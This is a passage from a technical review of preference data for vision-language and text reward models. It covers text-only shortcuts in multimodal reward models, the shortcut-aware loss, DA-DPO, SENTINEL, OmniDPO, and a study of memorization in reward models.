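where $C$ is a constant. (The paper's version also divides the logarithm by a scaling factor.) Every difference between the two distributions affects the score, whether or not it has anything to do with the truth. If a stock phrase appears in 20% of rejected answers and 5% of chosen ones, and is unrelated to everything else in them, its presence contributes $\log(0.05/0.20) = -1.39$ to an answer's score, even if the answer is entirely accurate. The result doesn't strictly cover an answer paired with its own edited copy, as in POVID, but the same incentive exists there.

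Length is the simplest trace to measure. The chosen answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. A model that learned from POVID to prefer shorter answers would pick the wrong answer in most RLHF-V pairs, which may partly explain why that transfer failed so completely.

But length explains only part of the problem. When Zichao Li's team removed examples from each test set until the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly. The RLHF-V model also reached 75.0% on POVID, where the length preference is the opposite of that in its training data.

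One remedy is to make the rejected answer differ from the chosen one by a single fact. Li and colleagues made edits such as changing "a red fence" to "a blue fence", which kept the author, style and length the same. A scoring layer trained on these edits scored 3 to 4 points higher on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench than one trained on the same number of pairs from RLAIF-V, an AI-labelled preference dataset.

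Even these pairs left a length effect. In about a third of them, the rejected answer was slightly shorter. Training on the same kind of data gave a two-billion-parameter model and an eight-billion-parameter model opposite length preferences. On the benchmark's safety category, where length strongly predicts the label, the smaller model's scoring layer got 99.8% and the larger model's got 19%.

### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

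Text-only accuracy at home shows that shortcuts are available. To measure how far they affect a standard model on other datasets, the team defined Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD). The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a text-only reward model on the same dataset as the standard one, from the same starting weights.
2. Run the text-only model on an away test set.
3. Split the test set into the pairs it gets right and the pairs it gets wrong.
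4. Subtract the standard model's accuracy on the second group from its accuracy on the first.

Suppose the text-only model gets 60 of 100 away pairs right. The standard model gets 50 of those 60 right (83%), but only 18 of the other 40 (45%). Its overall accuracy is 68%, and its SFD is 38 points. Overall accuracy doesn't show that the model does worse than chance when the text is misleading.

Across the six tests on new datasets, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. The standard models were therefore much more accurate on examples that a model without the image would also have judged correctly.

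Some of that difference would exist even without any shortcut, because two models with the same starting weights and training pairs tend to fail on the same difficult examples, and both will seem to fail on mislabeled pairs. SFD is therefore more useful for comparing two training methods than for directly measuring how much a model relies on text.

### The shortcut-aware loss

The team's remedy is to give more weight to training pairs that a text-only model finds hard. It trains two copies of the reward model side by side, one with images and one without. For each pair, let $\mathcal{L}$ be the Bradley–Terry loss of the copy with images and $\mathcal{L}_t$ the loss of the text-only copy. The pair's weight, which the team calls the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient, is

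$$\text{SFC} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t},$$

and the copy with images trains on the weighted loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sa}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{SFC}\cdot\mathcal{L}\big].$$

The text-only copy is still trained with its ordinary loss. The algorithm treats each weight as a fixed number when it updates the model, so training can't lower the model's loss by changing these weights. The text-only copy isn't needed after training, so scoring an answer takes the same compute as before.

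Here are the weights for four invented pairs. A positive score gap means that the model prefers the chosen answer.

| Pair | Text-only score gap | Score gap with image | $\mathcal{L}_t$ | $\mathcal{L}$ | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| B | −1 | +1 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| C | +2 | −1 | 0.13 | 1.31 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

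The copy with images is equally confident about A and B, but B counts 2.8 times as much because the text alone points to the wrong answer. In C, the text alone points to the right answer, but the copy with images gets the pair wrong. Ordinary training would make a large update to correct that mistake, which might teach the model the shortcut, whereas here the pair has very little weight. The weighted loss equals $\mathcal{L}\mathcal{L}_t/(\mathcal{L}+\mathcal{L}_t)$, which is always smaller than $\mathcal{L}_t$, so a pair that is easy from text alone can never add much to the total loss.

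Pair D shows a possible weakness. If both copies fail, the pair may require a close look at the image, or its label may be wrong. The weight is 0.50 in either case, higher than for A, so noisy labels could have more influence than easy, correct ones.

Shortcut-aware training raised the largest reward model's average accuracy on datasets it wasn't trained on from 68.1% to 78.5%, a gain of 10.4 points. SFD fell in all six of these cross-dataset tests. Average accuracy on test data from the training dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%, so a developer who tested only on that data would have rejected the better method. The gains on other datasets were smaller for reward models with about two billion and four billion parameters, at 6.4 and 6.8 points.

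Letting standard models split each picture into more patches, which gives them more visual detail, helped the POVID and RLHF-V models somewhat. But going from 6 patches to 12 barely reduced SFD, so the extra detail did little to stop the models from using the text.

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a related problem in reward models that judge generated images. Among the existing models it compared, none of those trained on human preferences was strong at both predicting preferences and visual reasoning. Its method, CrossPairs, recovered nearly all of the starting model's visual reasoning while preference accuracy stayed at 66.3%.

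The weighting scheme doesn't require the shortcut to be textual. The team suggests, for instance, replacing the text-only copy with one that has only the image background. Reward models for text alone also have shortcuts, which Ye and colleagues try to remove by a different method in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025).

### Fewer hallucinations but worse answers

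Zichao Li's team also used each reward model to choose one of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B to each question in three benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the chosen answers. MM-Vet tests skills such as recognizing objects and reading text in images, LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness, and MMHal-V tests faithfulness to the image. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Reward model used for selection | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
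|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, shortcut-aware | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, shortcut-aware | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, shortcut-aware | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Using the standard RLHF-V model improved the hallucination score from 3.26 to 3.55 but lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.4 to 39.9. The MM-Vet score may have dropped because RLHF-V's labels, like M-HalDetect's, reward only faithfulness and can favour less informative answers.

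The shortcut-aware version did better than the standard one in all nine comparisons, though some of the differences are small. MMHal-V takes its questions from MMHal-Bench, which has only 96, so a change from 3.70 to 3.74 means little. The grading is probably better than in earlier work, because MMHal-V lets the judge use the image as well as the text annotations. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench from the text annotations alone, which are incomplete.

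A reward model's accuracy on other datasets only roughly predicted its usefulness. The POVID model was close to chance on the datasets it wasn't trained on, but it still improved scores on two of the three benchmarks. It also beat the RLHF-V model on MM-Vet, even though its average accuracy on other datasets was 17 points lower.

### How much of the fall is disagreement between labels?

Responses in VLFeedback are rated for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, whereas POVID and RLHF-V are about faithfulness only. This casts doubt on the assumption in *The Devil Is in the Details* that all three datasets reward the same thing, faithful and helpful answers, so that one ideal scoring rule would fit them all. A model that had learned RLHF-V's preference perfectly could appear to fail on VLFeedback, for example by choosing a dull but accurate answer over a useful one with a small mistake.

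Labellers also disagree when they use the same criteria. Li, Xie and colleagues compared GPT-4V with human annotators on 200 VLFeedback pairs and found 76% agreement, the same as between two groups of humans. So even a reward model that reproduced human judgement exactly might match only about 76% of VLFeedback's labels. The RLHF-V model matched 67.5%, and the VLFeedback model matched 87.1%. Roughly 11 points of this 20-point gap could therefore come from differences between human and GPT-4V labels.

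Two of the team's results limit this objection. The worst transfer was from POVID to RLHF-V, which have the same stated criterion. Shortcut-aware training also gained 10.4 points on datasets the model wasn't trained on without changing any labels, so disagreement between labels can't have caused that part of the 23.2-point gap. Label disagreement could account for at most about 13 points, and probably less, because shortcuts also inflate scores on test data from the training dataset.

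### Why extra text data can still help

*RoVRM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) found that training on more text reduced the problem of reliance on text, though it might be expected to make it worse. Its reward model trains first on UltraFeedback, a large set of preferences between answers to text-only prompts, then on visual preference pairs with a written caption in place of each image, and finally on pairs with the images themselves.

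The RoVRM paper used each reward model to pick the best of eight answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. On LLaVA-Bench, the score was 66.7 without selection, 73.6 with a reward model trained only on visual pairs, and 82.0 with RoVRM. On AMBER, the hallucination rate was 37.1% without selection, 29.0% with the visual-only model, and 23.9% with RoVRM. Leaving out the text-only training phase lowered RoVRM's LLaVA-Bench score by 10.7 points, and leaving out the caption phase lowered it by 4.0.

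These results are compatible with the harm from textual shortcuts, because the text plays a different role. In POVID, the label should depend on the image, but a model can predict it from the wording for an unrelated reason. In a text-only preference pair, the prompt and the answers are the only evidence. A model can learn what makes an answer relevant or coherent from them, and this remains useful when there is an image. UltraFeedback's quirks are also unlikely to match those of the visual dataset, so a shortcut that works in one phase may fail in the next. In the caption phase, the text contains the facts that the answer has to match.

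Text data helped only in moderate amounts and when combined with images. Wang and colleagues were also concerned about conflicting preferences, so they selected the text pairs whose effect on the model's weights was most similar to that of the caption pairs. The 20,000 most similar pairs worked better than the 40,000 most similar. Training without visual preference pairs gave worse results, especially in reinforcement learning. But after the text phase, a reward model trained on 5,000 visual pairs matched one trained on all 83,000.

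*MSRL*, from the same lead author, applies a similar sequence to reward models that write out their verdicts. It raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 66.6% to 75.9% without additional multimodal labels. This is evidence that the model judges pairs from outside its training data more accurately, whereas RoVRM's main results concern the answers it selects.

Neither kind of result shows whether text training makes a reward model rely more on the image or only judge text better. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels and also graded LLaVA-Bench, so part of RoVRM's gain on LLaVA-Bench may come from producing the kind of answers GPT-4 rates highly. The lower hallucination rate on AMBER is harder to explain that way. Measuring SFD with and without the text phase would test reliance on the image more directly.

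## Preference-tuned vision-language models that overfit to easy pairs

When a vision-language model tuned with DPO learns the quirks of its preference data, those quirks affect its answers. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, attribute the problem to easy pairs, in which the rejected answer is obviously worse. They argue that the model keeps training on pairs it already gets right and learns too little from pairs where the better answer depends on a small visual detail. Their remedy, difficulty-aware DPO (DA-DPO), usually reduced hallucination more than plain DPO and preserved more general ability. The evidence that easy pairs cause the problem is weaker than the evidence that the remedy helps.

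### How the BPO dataset pairs good and bad answers

Most of the DA-DPO experiments use BPO, a dataset that Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) built without human labelling and described in *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*. Its chosen answers come from three existing training sets: about 58,000 detailed captions written by GPT-4V, 55,000 answers about images that contain text, and 54,000 answers from conversations about images. That makes about 168,000 pairs, though Qiu and colleagues report 180,000.

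Pi and colleagues made the rejected answers in two ways. First, they added noise to the internal representation of the image and had LLaVA answer. With less visual information, the model relies more on what is common in text. In one example, adding noise made the word "bear" less likely, until "person" and "man" became more likely. Second, they had the language model inside LLaVA rewrite the chosen answer with plausible mistakes, such as describing a silver watch case as gold.

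With both methods, a model may still learn to tell chosen captions from rejected ones by who wrote them, without checking the image, because GPT-4V wrote the chosen captions and a weaker model wrote or edited the rejected ones. Qiu and colleagues could have measured this by training a text-only model, but they did not.

### What the reward curves show

Qiu and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, on 90% of the pairs and held out the other 10%. They sorted the held-out pairs into four equal-sized groups by estimated difficulty and tracked each group's implicit reward during training. They did this with three ways of estimating difficulty and three random seeds.

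To summarize the curves, they defined the Area Under Gap (AUG):

$$\text{AUG} = \int_0^T \big[R_{\text{easy}}(t) - R_{\text{hard}}(t)\big]\,dt.$$

Here $R_{\text{easy}}(t)$ and $R_{\text{hard}}(t)$ are the rewards of the easiest and hardest groups at training step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. If the gap grows steadily from 0 to 2 over 1,000 steps, the AUG is 1,000.

Harder groups of pairs had lower rewards throughout training under both plain DPO and DA-DPO. Under DA-DPO, the rewards of the easier groups rose more slowly, and the AUG was smaller for all three estimates of difficulty. The results were almost the same across seeds.

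The case for overfitting rests on the benchmark results, because these curves show only that easy pairs are easier. Every pair in the curves is held out, so a rising reward on the easy ones means that what the model learned carries over to unseen BPO pairs. Overfitting to the training examples would widen the gap between training pairs and held-out pairs of the same difficulty, but the curves leave out the training pairs. They also can't reveal overfitting to the dataset, because the held-out pairs come from that same dataset. The smaller AUG doesn't show that DA-DPO reduced overfitting either, since the method limits the reward on easy pairs by design.

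### Estimating difficulty with CLIP and the model's own likelihoods

Nobody had labelled the pairs by difficulty, so Qiu and colleagues estimated it with two existing models. The first was CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors that are similar when the text fits the image. The second was LLaVA-1.5-7B itself, before tuning. For each pair they calculated two gaps:

$$c = \cos(f_w, v) - \cos(f_l, v), \qquad m = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x).$$

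In the first, $v$ is CLIP's vector for the image, and $f_w$ and $f_l$ are its vectors for the chosen and rejected answers. The second compares how likely the untuned LLaVA was to write each answer. A large positive gap marks an easy pair. The team put both gaps on a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting the dataset's average, dividing by the standard deviation and applying the cumulative normal distribution. A gap one standard deviation above average becomes 0.84.

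The two models do well on different kinds of pairs. A large version of CLIP scored the chosen answer higher in 89% of BPO's caption pairs but only 59% of its ordinary question pairs. LLaVA's likelihoods favored the chosen answer in 51% of the caption pairs, which is about chance, and 85% of the question pairs. The final estimate weights each model by its overall accuracy, which on BPO gave CLIP 53% of the weight and LLaVA 47%.

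Neither gap directly measures how hard an error is to see. CLIP processes only the beginning of a long caption, so its score doesn't reflect a mistake near the end. LLaVA's log-likelihood is summed over all tokens, which tends to give longer answers lower scores. When Qiu and colleagues divided the sum by the number of tokens to check the effect of length, the tuned model performed about as well.

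### How difficulty changes the strength of DPO

Write $\hat c$ and $\hat m$ for the two gaps on the 0-to-1 scale. Each pair gets a multiplier

$$\hat\beta = 1 + 0.53\,\hat c + 0.47\,\hat m,$$

which goes into the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat\beta\,\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l).$$

The multiplier ranges from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest. If $\beta$ is 0.2, an easy pair with $\hat c = 0.9$ and $\hat m = 0.6$ has a multiplier of 1.76 and an effective $\beta$ of 0.35. A hard pair with $\hat c = 0.2$ and $\hat m = 0.3$ has a multiplier of 1.25 and an effective $\beta$ of 0.25. With a larger $\beta$, the loss levels off after a smaller change in the model's probabilities, so an easy pair moves the model less in the end.

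DA-DPO gives easy pairs more weight at first and less only once the model has learned them, whereas Qiu and colleagues describe it simply as giving them less weight. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ has magnitude $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta\Delta)$. At the start of training $\Delta$ is 0, and the magnitude is 1.0 for the easiest pairs and 0.5 for the hardest. The order reverses when $\Delta$ passes 0.88, and at $\Delta = 2$ the magnitude is 0.04 for the easiest and 0.12 for the hardest.

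### Results on hallucination benchmarks

The main comparison between DPO and DA-DPO is uneven. For plain DPO, Qiu and colleagues used the BPO team's released model, which has a $\beta$ of 0.1. They trained DA-DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.2, which the method multiplies by about 1.5 on average, so the effective $\beta$ is about 0.3. They also trained plain DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.3, which makes a fairer comparison.

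| Hallucination benchmark | Untuned | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.3 | DA-DPO, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination (lower is better) | 36.4% | 35.7% | 29.4% | 28.0% |
| AMBER, real objects mentioned | 51.0% | 58.4% | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| AMBER, yes/no questions (F1) | 74.7 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination (lower is better) | 54.7% | 43.3% | 45.3% | 39.7% |
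| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (lower is better) | 57% | 53% | – | 50% |
| POPE, yes/no questions (F1) | 85.8 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 85.9 |

On AMBER descriptions, DA-DPO's advantage over plain DPO shrinks from 7.7 points to 1.4 when plain DPO has a similar average strength. On Object HalBench, the advantage grows from 3.6 points to 5.6. The 3-point difference on MMHal-Bench is about three of its 96 questions.

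The share of descriptions with a hallucination can be misleading when a model starts to mention more objects, because it then has more chances to make at least one mistake. With the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, plain DPO raised this share from 33.9% to 45.7% on AMBER, but the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell slightly, from 7.1% to 6.6%. The model was covering more of each scene. DA-DPO lowered both figures, to 32.2% and 5.1%.

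### Results on general benchmarks

| General benchmark | Untuned | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.3 | DA-DPO, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench (open-ended questions) | 63.8 | 70.5 | – | 75.4 |
| GQA (reasoning about scenes) | 62.0% | 45.3% | 56.8% | 59.8% |
| SEED-Bench (multiple choice) | 66.1% | 57.8% | 54.7% | 64.8% |
| MME, perception | 1,511 | 1,409 | 1,387 | 1,407 |
| MME, cognition | 308 | 315 | 311 | 323 |

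Preference tuning made LLaVA-1.5-7B better at open-ended conversation, as graded by GPT-4, but worse at answering questions about what an image shows. DA-DPO avoided most of the loss on GQA and SEED-Bench. It did not help with MME perception, where both methods lost about 100 points.

The 17-point drop on GQA seems specific to one model, because plain DPO scored between 56.8% and 58.9% at the other three values of $\beta$. The SEED-Bench result is more robust. Across four values of $\beta$, plain DPO scored between 47.9% and 57.7% and DA-DPO between 58.4% and 64.8%, so a larger $\beta$ alone can't explain the difference.

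DA-DPO preserved general ability less well in some other models. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a later model, kept its scores on GQA and SEED-Bench but fell from 80.0 to 73.7 on LLaVA-Bench. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 pairs, DA-DPO lowered the AMBER hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 48.8% to 42.3%. But the model also mentioned a smaller share of the objects actually in the images (57.6%, down from 68.0%) and lost 8 points on POPE and 6 on GQA. Its SEED-Bench score did not change, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed these losses.

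### Do easy pairs cause the damage?

Qiu and colleagues tested how useful easy pairs are by training with plain DPO on one difficulty group at a time. When they sorted pairs with CLIP, harder pairs were more useful. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 41.3% after training on the hardest quarter and 52.7% after training on the easiest, compared with 54.7% for the untuned model. When they sorted pairs by LLaVA's likelihoods, the hardest and easiest quarters gave almost the same result (46.7% and 46.3%), and the easiest quarter did slightly better on AMBER. They suspect that the hardest group contains mislabelled pairs, such as ones where the "rejected" answer is correct.

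At most, this shows that some easy pairs teach the model little. Removing them tests whether they do harm. Qiu and colleagues dropped the easiest 10%, 25% and 50% of pairs and ran plain DPO on the rest. All three versions did better than full-dataset DPO on GQA but worse on SEED-Bench. If easy pairs were the main cause of the lost ability, removing the easiest half should have helped on both. Qiu and colleagues attribute the result to the loss of variety in the data, which is plausible but doesn't establish that easy pairs caused the lost ability.

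Results with other preference data also suggest that something about BPO makes the damage worse. The team tuned the same model separately on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback and 10,000 human-labelled pairs from LLaVA-RLHF. Plain DPO lowered scores on GQA and SEED-Bench by only 1 to 3 points. BPO is more than 16 times larger than either set and has machine-made errors, and either difference could explain the greater damage. On both datasets, DA-DPO still lowered the AMBER hallucination rate by 5 to 6 points compared with plain DPO, though a larger effective $\beta$ may again explain part of the difference.

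### Hallucination benchmarks that share images with the tuning data

About a third of BPO consists of conversations about COCO photographs. Several of the hallucination benchmarks also use COCO images. Object HalBench consists of 300 images from COCO's validation set, according to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025). POPE also uses COCO validation images. AMBER combines images from COCO's 2014 test set with photographs from the website Unsplash (*AMBER*, 2023). GQA's photographs come from Visual Genome, which overlaps with COCO.

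COCO keeps its training, validation and test images separate, so this doesn't mean that the models trained on the test photographs. But most of the hallucination scores were measured on the same kind of everyday scene that appears in much of the tuning data. SEED-Bench, where plain DPO consistently lowered scores, takes its images from a different web collection. It also uses multiple-choice questions instead of descriptions, so the images may not be why scores fell.

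Tuning data and benchmarks can also share an object vocabulary. Compagnoni and colleagues had a model write two answers about each image, then used an object detector to find mentions of objects that weren't in the image. They used the answer with the smaller share of such mentions as the preferred one. The detector recognizes only COCO's 80 object categories, while the AMBER benchmark's annotations cover 337.

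The improvement was smaller on AMBER. At the strongest setting, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with a hallucinated object fell by 82% on Object HalBench, by 72% on another set of COCO validation images and by 58% on AMBER. For LLaVA-MORE-8B, the reductions were 82%, 77% and 63%. These results are consistent with part of the gain being specific to COCO's objects, but the benchmarks also extract and count objects differently, which may explain some of the difference.

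### SENTINEL: pairs from the model's own sentences

One way to limit side effects is to build preference pairs from text the model would have written anyway. SENTINEL, which Peng, Yang and colleagues presented in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* at the ICCV conference in 2025, does this one sentence at a time:

1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence of an image description.
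2. Two object detectors check the objects that each candidate mentions. An object counts as hallucinated only if both detectors fail to find it, and as real only if both find it.
3. A sentence with only real objects becomes the chosen answer and one with a hallucinated object the rejected answer.
4. The method adds a clean sentence to the description and repeats the process.

Training applies the DPO loss only to the new sentence. Both sentences come from the same model, so differences in authorship can't reveal the label, as they might in BPO.

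Peng and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 8,600 such pairs, using images from Visual Genome. The table compares their model with two other preference-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, RLAIF-V and TPO.

| Benchmark | Untuned | SENTINEL | RLAIF-V | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination (lower is better) | 52.7% | 4.3% | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination (lower is better) | 35.5% | 14.6% | 15.7% | 20.5% |
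| HallusionBench | 46.9% | 47.6% | 35.4% | 40.1% |
| VQAv2 | 78.5% | 78.4% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| TextVQA | 58.2% | 58.2% | 55.1% | 55.3% |
| ScienceQA | 66.8% | 69.2% | 68.2% | 67.1% |
| MM-Vet | 31.0 | 32.6 | 29.9 | 25.7 |

SENTINEL reduced hallucination mainly in descriptions of everyday photographs. It removed 92% of the hallucinated descriptions on Object HalBench and 59% on AMBER. On HallusionBench, which tests visual illusions and conflicts with background knowledge, the gain was only 0.7 points. That is smaller than the standard error of each score, which is about 1.5 points with 1,129 questions. The model kept its existing abilities, with steady scores on VQAv2 and TextVQA and small gains on ScienceQA and MM-Vet.

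Results on COCO-based tests can be badly misleading. RLAIF-V and TPO nearly eliminated hallucinated objects on the COCO-based Object HalBench, but on HallusionBench they scored 11 and 7 points lower, respectively, than the untuned model.

Peng and colleagues tested whether the model's own wording mattered by having GPT-4 rewrite both sentences in every pair. Tuning on the rewritten pairs gave nearly the same hallucination rate on Object HalBench (4.8% instead of 4.3%), but the MM-Vet score fell from 32.6 to 31.3, almost to the untuned model's score. This supports the idea that tuning on unfamiliar wording reduces general ability, although the effect is small and MM-Vet is a small benchmark.

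### OmniDPO: tuning for video and tuning for audio

Researchers can test for side effects more precisely in models that also take sound as input, because they can tune for one type of input and measure performance on the other. For *OMNIDPO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 9,141 preference pairs from 1,076 video clips. In some pairs, the chosen answer takes the soundtrack into account and the rejected one ignores it. Other pairs keep the same correct answer but add noise to the video or the audio, and the loss rewards the model for assigning that answer a higher probability when the input is clear than when it is noisy.

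The team tuned Qwen2.5-Omni with the video part of the loss alone, the audio part alone, or the full method. One of their tests, CMM, measures how often the model correctly answers "no" to questions about things that are absent from a clip.

| Tuning | Video questions | Audio questions | Questions on combined video and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 78.0% | 90.5% |
| Video loss only | 88.5% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
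| Audio loss only | 82.5% | 82.5% | 93.5% |
| Full OmniDPO | 89.5% | 83.5% | 94.5% |

Tuning on video alone raised scores by 2 points on video questions but lowered them by 15 on audio questions and by more than 24 on questions that combined the two. Tuning on audio alone lowered video scores by only 4 points. Scores differ in half-point steps, which suggests that each is based on about 200 questions, so the 4-point loss could be chance, but the larger losses could not.

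The harm varied by benchmark. On a second benchmark, AVHBench, video-only tuning barely changed accuracy on questions about imagined sounds (from 67.6% to 66.3%), and audio-only tuning raised accuracy on questions about imagined sights from 74.1% to 80.9%. Training on both kinds of input avoided the losses on CMM.

### Documents and diagrams

Some of the largest losses appear on documents. In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested tuned models on KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of identity cards, invoices and similar documents with added blur, low contrast or hidden areas. Plain DPO lowered accuracy from 43.5% to 29.0%, even though the 8,000 tuning examples, from RLAIF-V and TextVQA, included photographs with text in them. The team's own method, OPPO, trains the model to be more confident in a correct answer when the relevant part of the image is clearer. With OPPO, accuracy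 still fell to 31.6%.

This did not show up in other tests. After plain DPO, accuracy on TextHalu-Bench, which covers text in ordinary scenes, rose by 0.3 points, and the average of three general benchmarks fell by only 0.3 points.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the main problem may be weakened instruction following rather than the document images. KIE-HVQA has long prompts full of instructions, and tuning a model of this size may have made it worse at following them. Asking the same questions with short prompts would help separate the two explanations.

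The loss was smaller on AI2D, a set of questions about scientific diagrams. The strongest version of Compagnoni and colleagues' object-detector method lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by 1.7 points and LLaVA-MORE-8B's by 2.8. On MMMU, a broader benchmark of university-level questions with charts, tables and scientific figures, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved slightly, while LLaVA-MORE-8B lost 2.6 points.

There is even less evidence for medical scans and satellite images. The main results for DA-DPO, SENTINEL, OPPO and the object-detector method include no separate score for either, so they can't show whether a model that hallucinates fewer objects in everyday photographs also hallucinates fewer findings in X-rays.

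## What reward models memorize from preference data

A drop in accuracy on a new dataset shows that a model learned something specific to the old one, but not what it learned. To investigate this in reward models for text, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained one model 25 times on different parts of the same data and compared how it ranked each pair with and without that pair in training. They conclude that reward models memorize the wrong pairs and rely on shortcuts specific to the dataset. Their evidence for the shortcuts is stronger than their evidence that memorization causes the loss of accuracy on new data.

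### Counterfactual memorization

A reward model that ranks a training pair correctly may have memorized it, or it may have learned a rule that would have given the right order anyway. Counterfactual memorization (CM) separates the two:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{pair held out}\big].$$

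Here $P$ is the probability a model gives the correct order, and each average is over many trained models. Suppose the chosen answer is a single word and the rejected one a long paragraph. Models trained on this pair give the correct order an average probability of 0.80, and models trained without it give 0.30, so the pair's CM is 0.50. For a pair in which the paragraph was the chosen answer, the averages might be 0.95 and 0.92, for a CM of only 0.03. Averages of 0.15 and 0.12 would also give a CM of 0.03, so Verhoeven and colleagues analyse both probabilities as well as the difference.

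The idea of counterfactual memorization comes from Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied it to language models to filter out "common" memorization, such as general knowledge, which a model would learn from other examples anyway.

### Twenty-five training runs on two datasets

Verhoeven and colleagues used two collections of conversations in which people rated the answers to their own prompts. PRISM has 57,900 preference pairs from about 1,400 people. In the first turn, the answers came from a pool of 21 language models, and users scored each from 1 to 100. COMMUNITY, the English part of a larger dataset, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States. A single model wrote all the answers in COMMUNITY, and users marked the best of four.

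The reward model was Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with trainable weights equal in number to about 2% of the full model's. For each dataset, the team trained separate copies on 25 subsets, with each pair included in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. They split the data by user, so each person's choices were either all in a model's training data or all held out.

They trained for three passes over the data, although held-out accuracy peaked after one and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. The extra training makes memorization easier to study but probably exaggerates it compared with normal practice. The held-out averages are also noisy, because each pair has only five held-out runs. If a pair's probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, its held-out average would have a standard error of 0.09.

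### Which features predict memorization

To find out what memorized pairs have in common, the team described each answer with 84 features, including length, emotional tone, politeness and whether it complied with the request. They also included the datasets' information about users and answering models. A small neural network then used the differences between the two answers in each pair to predict the pair's probabilities and CM.

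On pairs it hadn't seen, this regression had an $R^2$ of 0.39 for CM on PRISM and 0.33 on COMMUNITY, so most of the variation in memorization remains unexplained. It predicted the probabilities themselves better, with an $R^2$ of 0.56 on PRISM and 0.63 on COMMUNITY for pairs in the reward model's training data, and 0.52 and 0.38 for held-out pairs. Some of the unexplained variation in CM is noise, and a feature that affects both probabilities equally can't explain the difference between them.

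The table shows how far each group of features moved the regression's prediction, up or down, on average.

| Feature group | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | PRISM, CM | COMMUNITY, in training | COMMUNITY, held out | COMMUNITY, CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Strength of preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
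| Compliance, refusal and similar | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| User traits | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

These are associations, and the ranking depends on the measure of importance. The answering model contributes most to predicting CM on PRISM, but a regression on this feature group alone explained only 2% of the variation.

The team repeated the PRISM experiment with a three-billion-parameter model, using fewer runs, to check whether model size affected the results. The larger model memorized slightly more and did only slightly better on held-out pairs. CM correlated strongly between the two sizes, and the same feature groups ranked highest. Verhoeven and colleagues don't extend the conclusion to models above ten billion parameters.

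### Pairs with a strong preference

In both datasets, the model gained most from training on pairs where people strongly preferred one answer. On PRISM, the probability of the correct order rose steadily with the gap between the user's two scores when the pair was in the training data. For held-out pairs, it hardly rose except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization. They argue that an ideal reward model would learn obvious cases from general rules and memorize only the close ones.

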